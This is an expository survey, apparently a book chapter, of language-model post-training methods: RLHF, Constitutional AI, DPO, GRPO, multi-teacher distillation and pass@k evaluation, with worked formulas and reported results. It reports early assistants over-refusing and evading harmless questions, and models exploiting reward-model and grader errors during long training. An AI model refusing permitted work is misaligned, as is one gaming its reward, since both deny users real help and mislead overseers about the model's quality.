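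The harmlessness data caused problems because refusing is an easy way to be harmless. Early versions of the model recommended therapy at any sign of displeasure from the user. Workers always chose the worse answer and continued the conversation from there, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few of thoughtful replies. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

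Bai and colleagues also noticed that, for much of the training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Selecting the best of several answers from an unchanged model produces a similar curve. They conjectured, but did not test, that training in this stretch might only make some of the model's existing behaviors more likely, and that new skills would show up as a departure from this relationship.

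### A model that revises and judges

Eight months later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human judgements of harm with a model's. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles in plain English, which a model used first to write demonstrations and then to compare responses.

The demonstrations start from a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. A program then picks one of the principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer and rewrite it. In its new answer, the model says that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and advises against it. The team did this four times in a row for each of 182,831 prompts, which gave about 731,000 revised answers. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had written the rest. To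 preserve helpfulness, the team also included two answers from the helpful model for each of 135,296 ordinary prompts. They then fine-tuned a base model on all of these demonstrations, about a million in total, none of which had an answer written by a person.

For the comparisons, the fine-tuned model writes two answers, A and B, to each harmful prompt. Another model, usually a base model, reads them with a randomly drawn principle and a multiple-choice question about which is better. The probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" become the label. If it gives A a probability of 0.7, the reward model's loss is:

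L = −0.7 · ln P(A preferred) − 0.3 · ln P(B preferred)

This loss is lowest when the reward model also predicts 0.7, so the model learns how clear each case is as well as which answer was preferred. Labels of this kind worked much better than plain zeros and ones. When the judging model reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60% to keep the trained assistant from giving extreme answers.

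The reward model's training data combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and reinforcement learning followed as usual. Earlier training on the revised demonstrations had made harmless answers more common, so reinforcement learning needed less searching to find them.

Crowdworkers judged the final assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, and it almost never evaded a question. Part of that advantage came from Anthropic's new instructions to testers to prefer answers that explain a refusal; the workers who supplied the older assistant's data had often rewarded evasion. With too much training, the assistant began adding reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts.

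Human judgement now entered the method through the principles and a few worked examples, and people still made all the comparisons about helpfulness.

### Llama 2: fifty comparisons for every demonstration

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a 70-billion-parameter chat model and several smaller ones. The team began SFT with public instruction data, then found that several thousand carefully written demonstrations gave better results than millions from other sources. It stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations. In a manual check of 180 examples, the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own, so the team moved its annotation budget to comparisons.

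At the start of the project, many of its members favoured demonstrations, which carry information about every token. They changed their minds because a model that imitates annotators also learns from their worst answers, and cannot learn to write better answers than the best annotators do. However, a check of 180 examples cannot show how the model would have performed with several times as many demonstrations.

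Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for each demonstration, and drew on another 1.5 million from public datasets. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model and marked how much better their choice was, on a four-point scale. The team used this rating in the loss for its reward models. With σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), the function in the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss is:

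L = −ln σ( r_chosen − r_rejected − m )

The margin m is larger when the annotator saw a bigger difference. If the scores are 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. With that margin, the scores must be two points apart for the loss to fall to 0.31.

Because helpfulness and safety can conflict, Meta trained a separate reward model for each. Reinforcement learning used the safety score for risky kinds of prompts and for any answer that scored below 0.15 on safety, and the helpfulness score for the rest. At that threshold, 89% of the answers the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The helpfulness model predicted annotators' choices 80.7% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, and 54.7% when they saw almost no difference. Accuracy was still improving with more data when collection ended.

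New comparisons arrived weekly, and Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model. The first four used only rejection sampling. For each prompt, the latest 70-billion-parameter model wrote K answers, and the best reward model available picked one:

y* = the answer among y₁, …, y_K with the highest r(x, y)

The team then fine-tuned the model on the selected answers, as if they were demonstrations. For the last version, it applied PPO after this step. PPO learns from one answer per prompt but updates the model continually, while rejection sampling compares many answers from a model that stays fixed until the next round. The team trained the smaller models in the series on the large model's selected answers, a form of distillation, instead of running rejection sampling with each one.

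Repeated rounds of training could also make the model lose skills. The third version, trained only on samples from the second, became worse at rhyming. Adding the best samples from all earlier rounds to the training data fixed this.

In 2023, human raters compared the largest chat model with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT on roughly 4,000 prompts. They preferred the chat model on 36% and rated the two as tied on 31.5%. The prompts did not cover programming or reasoning.

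### From the best model's formula to the DPO loss

Unlike PPO, DPO needs no reward model and no new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the exact formula for the best model under a KL penalty, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. The Bradley–Terry formula, however, needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both. If y_w is the answer a labeller chose and y_l the one they rejected, subtraction removes it:

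r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β · ln( π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · ln( π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

The probability that the labeller prefers y_w is σ of this difference. It now depends only on two language models, one of them the unknown best model π*. The last step puts the model in training, π, in its place and fits it to the labellers' choices exactly as one would fit a reward model:

Δ = β · ln( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · ln( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

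L_DPO = −ln σ(Δ)

At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so Δ is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, the value Meta later used for Llama 3, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one raises Δ to 0.14 and lowers the loss to 0.63. The predicted preference is then only 53%. A prediction of 73% requires Δ = 1, which means the ratio between the two probabilities must grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If this change is spread evenly over answers of 284 tokens, the average in Llama 3's comparisons, each token of the chosen answer becomes only about 1.8% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 1.8% less likely.

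Each training step raises ln π(y_w) and lowers ln π(y_l) with a strength of β · σ(−Δ), so the adjustment is strongest for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round and weaker for pairs it ranks correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. With it, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

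### Fixed pairs and fresh ones

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. In the example, the loss would also fall to 0.63 if the chosen answer became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. The lost probability would then go to answers that nobody has compared, and a fixed set of pairs contains no information about whether those are any good. In PPO, the reward model would score such answers as soon as the model began to write them. The lack of this feedback is DPO's main weakness. Its comparisons usually come from an earlier version of the model or from other models, so they become less representative of the model's own answers as it trains.

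Meta used DPO for Llama 3 even though the method can end up training on answers unlike those the current model would write. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, on large models, DPO took less computation than PPO and gave better results, especially on precise instructions. To limit the mismatch, Meta worked in six rounds, and in each one annotators compared answers from the latest models. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used mainly the newest batches for DPO because their answers were closest to the current model's. It discarded pairs in which the annotator had seen little difference.

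It also made two changes to the loss. The first left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a message. These tokens appear in both answers, so the loss was raising and lowering their probability at once, and models had begun to repeat themselves or stop abruptly. The second added the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2, to keep that answer's probability from falling.

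Online DPO goes further and makes new pairs throughout training. The French company Mistral used it for its small open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, described in *Ministral 3* (2026). For each prompt, the current model writes two answers, and a reward model estimates the probability p that the first is better. Apart from some rescaling, the loss weights both possible outcomes:

L = −p · ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · ln σ(−Δ)

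Here Δ treats the first answer as the chosen one. An answer that falls into an endless loop automatically loses, which corrects a fault that appears only when the model generates its own text. Mistral found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT alone or DPO on fixed pairs. This agrees with the summarisation experiment by Swamy and colleagues, in which fresh pairs also did better.

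Online DPO improves on the original method, but it again requires a reward model and constant generation of answers. DPO was originally attractive because it needed neither. Online DPO still avoids PPO's extra network for estimating the expected score.

### Llama 3's model-written demonstrations

Llama 3 generated most of its own demonstrations. For each of the annotators' prompts, the best model from the previous round generated between 10 and 30 answers, and the reward model selected one for SFT. SFT on such answers trains a model to routinely give the kind of answer it previously gave only occasionally.

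People still wrote a small part of the data. Human annotations made up 2.4% of the SFT data for languages other than English. Annotators also often improved the answer they had just chosen, by editing it or by telling the model what to change. Each edit gave the reward model a ranking of three answers, with the edited one first.

For programming, Meta generated more than 2.7 million examples, about a hundred times the number of demonstrations that people had written for Llama 2. At first, training on answers from the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, improved the models with 8 and 70 billion, but it did not help the largest model itself and could make it worse. Meta then added programs that looked for errors in the code and ran it against tests the model had written, and the model revised whatever failed. The test results indicated which answers were right, information that the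 model's unselected answers did not provide. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision.

When Meta kept only training code that an earlier Llama 3 model rated perfect in both correctness and style, the new model's scores dropped, because this removed mostly the hardest problems. Meta then revised answers to those problems until they passed. Its two automatic measures of quality, the reward model's score and a rating by Llama 3, often disagreed, and Meta kept examples that did well on either.

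### What each stage added in Tülu 3

The recipes above mix their stages in repeated rounds, which makes each stage's contribution hard to identify. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) ran the stages once, in a fixed order, on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and the Allen Institute released the data, the code and the model after every stage. SFT came first, then DPO on pairs that included the SFT model's own answers. The third stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an answer earns a reward only if a program confirms it is correct.

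Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the approximate scale as a million demonstrations, up to a million preference pairs and on the order of 10,000 checkable problems. Models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote most of the demonstrations. These are the results for the largest model, with 405 billion parameters:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
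| Average of ten tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, how often a model judge prefers the answer | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| IFEval, precise instructions | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| MATH, competition problems | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| PopQA, factual questions | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

Most of each stage's gain in the average score comes from a single test. DPO's gain of about 2 points would shrink to 0.3 without AlpacaEval, as would RLVR's gain of about 1 point without MATH. Each stage mainly improved what its training signal measured, with preference pairs making answers more likeable and checked answers making the mathematics more accurate. Recall of facts did not change after SFT, as expected if that knowledge comes from pre-training.

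On the same ten tests, Meta's own post-trained version of this base model averaged 79.0. A single pass through three stages, with mostly model-written data, produced a slightly higher average than six rounds with human comparisons. But the institute had developed its recipe with these tests in mind, which gave it an advantage.

The institute's Olmo 3 models (2025) kept the same three stages. In *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), a Portuguese group, Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, adapted Olmo 3's preference method for AMALIA, a 9-billion-parameter model for European Portuguese, and published scores from before and after DPO. They first fine-tuned the model on about 3.2 billion tokens, nearly a fifth of them from a collection derived from Tülu 3's. The fine-tuned model then generated 32 answers to each of 200,000 prompts. A reward model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring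 answers to each prompt formed a pair.

This improved the model overall but made it worse at mathematics and at following instructions. The researchers suspected that the reward model gave high scores to answers that ignored part of the request, so they built other pairs without using it. For mathematics, they took the chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, assuming the larger model's answers would usually be better. With these and some public datasets, they had 478,000 pairs.

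After DPO on the full set, AMALIA's score on Portuguese school exams rose from 63.1% to 68.4% and its score for following instructions from 56.7% to 61.6%. Its rate of unsafe replies fell by more than half on all three safety tests. But its score on grade-school mathematics still dropped from 58.8% to 52.4%. Tülu 3's MATH score also fell during DPO and recovered only with RLVR, a stage AMALIA did not have.

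### When judgements become demonstrations

By this point, the two kinds of data had become hard to tell apart. Rejection sampling turns a preference into a demonstration, since the answer that a reward model picks goes into the SFT data. AMALIA's team also turned demonstrations into comparisons. For some prompts, it used an answer from its SFT data as the chosen one and the fine-tuned model's own attempt as the rejected one, without anybody judging the pair.

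Preferences can pass from one model to another through SFT. Mistral trained its Ministral models to match the token probabilities of a larger model. *Ministral 3* reports that a larger model with preference training was always a substantially better teacher than one with only SFT, and that the advantage remained after the small models had their own preference training. A recipe that lists only "SFT" may therefore depend on many human comparisons made for another model.

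SFT still does not use the rejected answers, though, while DPO and reinforcement learning do. The amounts below are not strictly comparable because so many demonstrations now come from models. Annotators wrote Llama 2's demonstrations, whereas producing one for Llama 3 usually took only computing time.

| Recipe | Demonstrations | Preference data | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 12,725, written by labellers | Human rankings of answers to 33,207 prompts | SFT, reward model, PPO |
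| Anthropic, April 2022: Bai and colleagues | None; context distillation instead | About 118,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness | Context distillation, then reward model and PPO, updated about weekly |
| Constitutional AI, December 2022: Bai and colleagues | About 1 million, written by a model | 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 by a model for harmlessness | SFT, reward model, reinforcement learning |
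| *Llama 2* (2023) | 27,540, written by annotators; later also selected model answers | 1,418,091 human comparisons, plus public datasets | SFT, then rounds of reward modelling and rejection sampling, with PPO at the end |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) | Mostly model-written, including over 2.7 million for code | Human comparisons, with new ones in every round | Six rounds of reward model, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
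| Tülu 3 (2024): Lambert and colleagues | About 1 million, mostly model-written | Up to about 1 million pairs, partly with the SFT model's own answers | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| AMALIA (2026), partly after Olmo 3: Simplício and colleagues | About 3.2 billion tokens, mostly model-written | 478,000 pairs, mostly model-written | SFT, DPO |
| *Ministral 3* (2026), instruct version | Selected examples, with a larger model's token probabilities as the target | New pairs throughout training, ranked by a reward model | SFT, online DPO |

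## 2025 to 2026: checked answers and merged specialists change the recipe

Tülu 3, which introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), used checked answers in a short final stage. DeepSeek made them the centre of post-training in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models built on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero learned from checked answers alone, while R1, the version meant for users, also learned from demonstrations and preference data.

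### Reinforcement learning on a base model

In each training prompt, the team instructed R1-Zero to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program then gave two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for following the format. The program checked mathematics by comparing the final result with a known answer, and code by running tests. The team left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen models exploit the reward models' errors in long training runs.

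Guo and colleagues skipped SFT because they suspected that human solutions would limit the model. People often write down the steps that worked and leave out the checking and second thoughts.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7%. Its answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, and its use jumped after about 8,000 of the 10,400 training steps. Training did not directly reward length or checking, so presumably answers with more checking were right more often.

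However, the base model had already been trained on such reasoning. Its pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include those answers on purpose. Guo and colleagues think this data let the base model produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then select. That would explain why R1-Zero could start reinforcement learning without demonstrations when the smaller Llama model that Chu and colleagues tried could not. Whether reinforcement learning creates new ability is a separate dispute.

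### Scoring a group of answers against its own average

DeepSeek trained both models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, judges an answer against the score that a second network expected. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and judges each answer against the others. If a group of G answers receives rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is:

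Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model answers a question four times, always in the right format, and only the first answer is correct. The rewards for correctness are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct answer would get 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. GRPO therefore weights rare successes and rare failures most heavily. If all four were right, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean, so the model would learn nothing from the question.

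The full objective compares the model's current probability for an answer with its probability when it wrote that answer. With ρᵢ for the ratio of the two, training maximises the average over the group of:

min( ρᵢ · Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range, so changing an answer's probability further in the rewarded direction doesn't increase the objective. The last term is the KL penalty, which DeepSeek kept weak by setting β to 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's changes without keeping it close to the base model.

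GRPO saves the memory and computation that PPO needs for its second network, which is usually about as large as the model itself. Its task is also hard in long reasoning, because the network must predict from a half-finished answer whether the model will later find its mistake. In DeepSeek's test on competition mathematics, PPO at its usual setting did considerably worse than GRPO but did almost as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage is convenience.

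R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, or about 5.3 million answers in all. InstructGPT had written 256,000.

### Why R1 brought demonstrations back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it often gave users only the result. It was also weak at tasks outside its training, such as writing and following precise instructions. None of this had lowered its reward. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages, again starting from the base model.

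DeepSeek first ran SFT on a few thousand demonstrations. To make them, it generated answers with R1-Zero and kept the correct, readable ones. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek chose this style largely for commercial reasons, since users like reasoning in the first person. Guo and colleagues warn that it may also lead users to trust the model more than they should.

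The second stage was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with an extra reward based on the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly reduced programming performance.

By then R1 reasoned well but still lacked practice in tasks that no program can check. For the third stage, DeepSeek sampled several answers per problem from the model and kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 demonstrations of reasoning. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers, translation and other tasks, mostly from the data for its earlier model DeepSeek-V3. The set had about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly 7,000 times as many as InstructGPT's demonstrations. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the original base model on this set, so the final model learned from demonstrations what the earlier one had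 learned in the second stage. It used the same set to train smaller Qwen and Llama models.

The last stage mixed problems with checked answers and general requests scored by reward models. To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, in random order, and the team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and similar lengths. A separate safety model learned from 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the reward kept rising while programming scores fell. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) attributes this order to the fragility of preference rewards, which became usable only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

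| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first SFT | After reasoning RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval, precise instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
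| AlpacaEval 2, preference of a model judge | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Training on the first demonstrations made R1 much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but 19 points worse on AIME. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of those points. The last stage added 25 points on AlpacaEval but fewer than 2 on AIME. As in Tülu 3, each stage mostly improved what its training signal measured.

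In early 2025, R1 matched the 79.2% AIME score of OpenAI's o1, whose recipe was secret. R1-Zero remained ahead of R1 on GPQA, and by 9 points on a Chinese mathematics olympiad. Demonstrations may have weakened R1's reasoning somewhat, but R1-Zero also had a much longer run of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero, whose main practical use was to write demonstrations for R1, took 101,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU-hours. R1 took 41,000, and making the SFT data took 5,000. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price, the total was $294,000, excluding the base model's pre-training.

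### Separate specialists, then one model

Each of R1's reinforcement learning stages trained one model on all its tasks at once. This became harder as companies added more kinds of task, because training that improves one skill can weaken another, and a mathematics problem needs a very different set-up from a software project in which the model edits files and runs commands.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes another way of organising the work, for a 309-billion-parameter model by the Chinese company Xiaomi. Its three steps are:

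1. Fine-tune the base model on millions of demonstrations from many fields.
2. Make copies of the result and train each one separately, usually with reinforcement learning, for a field such as mathematics, programming, web search or safety.
3. Go back to the fine-tuned model and train it to combine the skills of these specialists.

The third step is multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs or probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the student writes an answer to a prompt, and a program sends that answer to the specialist for the prompt's field. The specialist calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer, without writing an answer of its own.

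For each token yₜ, the training signal is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

Aₜ = ln( π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is ln 3, or 1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.30. When the two probabilities are equal, the signal is zero. The signal's average over the student's own answers is the negative of the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher, so maximising that average brings the student closer to each specialist in that specialist's field.

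GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whether the token is part of the decisive step or a mistake. A teacher model can identify the token where the student went wrong. MOPD also corrects the student on text the student wrote itself, unlike SFT on the teacher's answers. Xiaomi's default version adds the usual reward for a correct final answer, so training can move the student away from the teacher when the teacher is wrong.

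These are some of Xiaomi's results:

| Test | Student before merging | Best teacher | Student after merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp, web search | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

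The student matched its teachers on mathematics and programming, but made less than a third of the possible gain on web search. In creative writing, the best teacher was an earlier version of the student, and the student's score still fell by almost 4 points.

### What merging saves

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared the method with its alternatives on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, then measured how much of the specialists' improvement each method passed on to a single model:

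| Method | Share of improvement kept |
| --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on all three fields together | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning on one field after another | 78% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 82% |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 33% |
| Adding up the specialists' changes to the parameters | 86% |
| MOPD | 94% |

MOPD reached the specialists' level after about 25,000 answers in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering. The joint run needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each field to come close. Much of that difference arises because the student in MOPD gets a signal for every token. Reading an answer is also much faster than writing one, since a teacher can process a finished answer in one pass while the student has to produce it token by token. Ma and colleagues ran the teachers on separate machines while the student was writing other answers, so the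 teachers added almost no time.

By these figures, the merging step used far fewer answers than the joint run. But each specialist had already trained on 150,000 to 175,000 answers of its own, so the specialists and the merge together used at least as many answers as the joint run.

The larger saving is in time and in work repeated after failures. Specialists can train at the same time, each with its own settings. Reinforcement learning often fails and has to be restarted, and restarting a joint run means repeating the training for every field. In this experiment, restarting the software specialist would repeat at most 150,000 answers, while restarting the joint run could repeat about 500,000.

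A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen3 model, the student scored 45.6% on AIME 2025, no better than before the merge. With the original specialist, it scored 51.5%. In a variant that used the larger teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, the score fell to 0.9%. The larger model would have worded its answers differently, so it gave low probabilities to much of what the student wrote. The student learned what to avoid but rarely wrote anything to which the teacher gave a high probability. Specialists trained from the same fine-tuned model as the student do not have this problem.

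### Variations and doubts

DeepSeek adopted a similar plan for a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each specialist starts from the base model and gets its own SFT before GRPO, whereas Xiaomi's specialists share one general SFT stage. The student then learns from the teachers' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, not just for the tokens it chose. This gives the student more information at each position, but such a signal is resource-intensive to serve, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes merging twelve specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model in the same way.

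Lambert counts nine specialists for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nemotron goes through two rounds of merging. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) explains that Nemotron uses an earlier version of the student as the teacher in fields that no specialist covers, because learning from new teachers can erode what the student already knows. GLM-5, a Chinese model, goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before the merge. Lambert adds that companies are far from unanimous about the method.

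Later work also found that the method does not always merge skills evenly. *Open-MOPD* (2026) traces part of the problem to answer length. The loss counts tokens, so if two fields have the same number of prompts but answers in one are ten times as long, that field supplies about 91% of the training signal. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *No Pain, More Gain*, found that the result depends heavily on the student's starting point, and that benchmark scores are a poor guide to choosing the best one.

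Some researchers doubt that on-policy training is needed. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on fixed data matched MOPD, and merging parameters recovered most of the gains. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) runs specialists that share a base model on a few hundred of their own answers, then uses a formula to calculate merged parameters layer by layer. The merged model was more accurate on average than either specialist. If that holds for larger models, later recipes may keep the separate specialists but merge them differently.

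### Where demonstrations and preferences went

Demonstrations now appear much earlier in training, and models generate most of them. Mid-training used about 4 trillion of MiMo-V2-Flash's 27 trillion tokens. Around 5% of those 4 trillion, or roughly 200 billion tokens, were synthetic reasoning. By that count, the model trained on almost fifty times as much worked reasoning before post-training as R1's second SFT set contained. Xiaomi's own specialist models then generated the answers for the SFT stage. Mid-training and SFT both prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

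Human preferences play a smaller role than in InstructGPT, where the whole reward came from them. Programs now score the answers they can check. For qualities such as helpfulness and safety, Xiaomi uses a grading model, which is a language model that scores an answer using a detailed list of criteria and a reference answer. It needs no new preference data for each task. Human judgement enters through the criteria, much as it entered Anthropic's Constitutional AI through the written principles.

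Grading models also help with answers that a program can only partly check. Two correct answers may look different, so Xiaomi combines programs with a model that compares the student's result with a reference solution. But a grading model can be wrong in consistent ways, and with long training the student will learn to exploit those errors, as it does with a reward model. For tasks without a reliable signal, DeepSeek used human annotation for R1's demonstrations and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Guo and colleagues considered writing one such task and called longer training on it an open challenge.

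### Where the computing power goes

For InstructGPT, reinforcement learning took about 1.6% as much computation as pre-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) presents an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computing power. Pre-training falls from 67% of the total in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. These figures come from outside the two companies, and those for the later quarters are themselves estimates.

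Even with a smaller share, the amount of computing power used for pre-training grew if the two companies' total increased more than about 9.6-fold over the period. Kourabi and Patel of SemiAnalysis wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that large gains were coming from more reinforcement learning and that pre-training was still improving.

At least one major model, GPT-5, used less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, the research group Epoch AI argues that OpenAI focused on post-training because an extra dollar bought more improvement there, but could not expand it quickly enough to use as much computation as GPT-4.5 had. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, and thought that GPT-5's total computation, including experiments, was probably higher than GPT-4.5's.

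Reinforcement learning also uses computing power differently from pre-training, where every token of a text provides a signal and the chips process many tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model must first write its attempts. Lambert cites a day of training at Microsoft in which the median attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science but 93 minutes for software engineering, with 249 turns between the model and its tools. The models that grade these attempts also need computing power. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI assumed that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, a chip does half as much calculation in an hour of reinforcement learning as in an hour of pre-training.

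A stage's share of computing power therefore doesn't show how much of the model's ability comes from that stage. For example, an attempt at a software project may take an hour and a half and produce a single reward.

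## 2025 to 2026: does post-training add ability, or bring out what pre-training left?

Reinforcement learning alone made R1-Zero about five times as accurate on AIME, the school mathematics competition. A single attempt at each problem cannot show whether the base model is unable to solve the ones it missed or solves them occasionally, so researchers give it many attempts at each one.

### What many attempts measure

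The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and a 99.4% chance in 256.

A test score averages pass@k over many problems, so the model that scores lower at k = 1 can score higher when k is large. Suppose each attempt by a base model has a 20% chance of success on half the problems in a test and a 2% chance on the other half. After reinforcement learning, the model always solves the first half and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 11% and the trained model 50%. With 256 attempts, the base model scores 99.7% and the trained model still scores 50%.

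In practice nobody knows p. Researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k attempts would include a success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If one of four attempts is correct and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so the estimate is 50%. Putting p = 1/4 into the first formula would give 44%, and this shortcut underestimates on average.

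A high pass@k can also reflect luck. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Luck matters less on programming tasks, because a random program seldom passes a set of tests. Even a correct answer that isn't luck may be useless to someone who cannot tell which of the 256 answers is right. Pass@k measures what further training might bring out of a model, which can be far more than users can get from it now.

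### Base models that catch up

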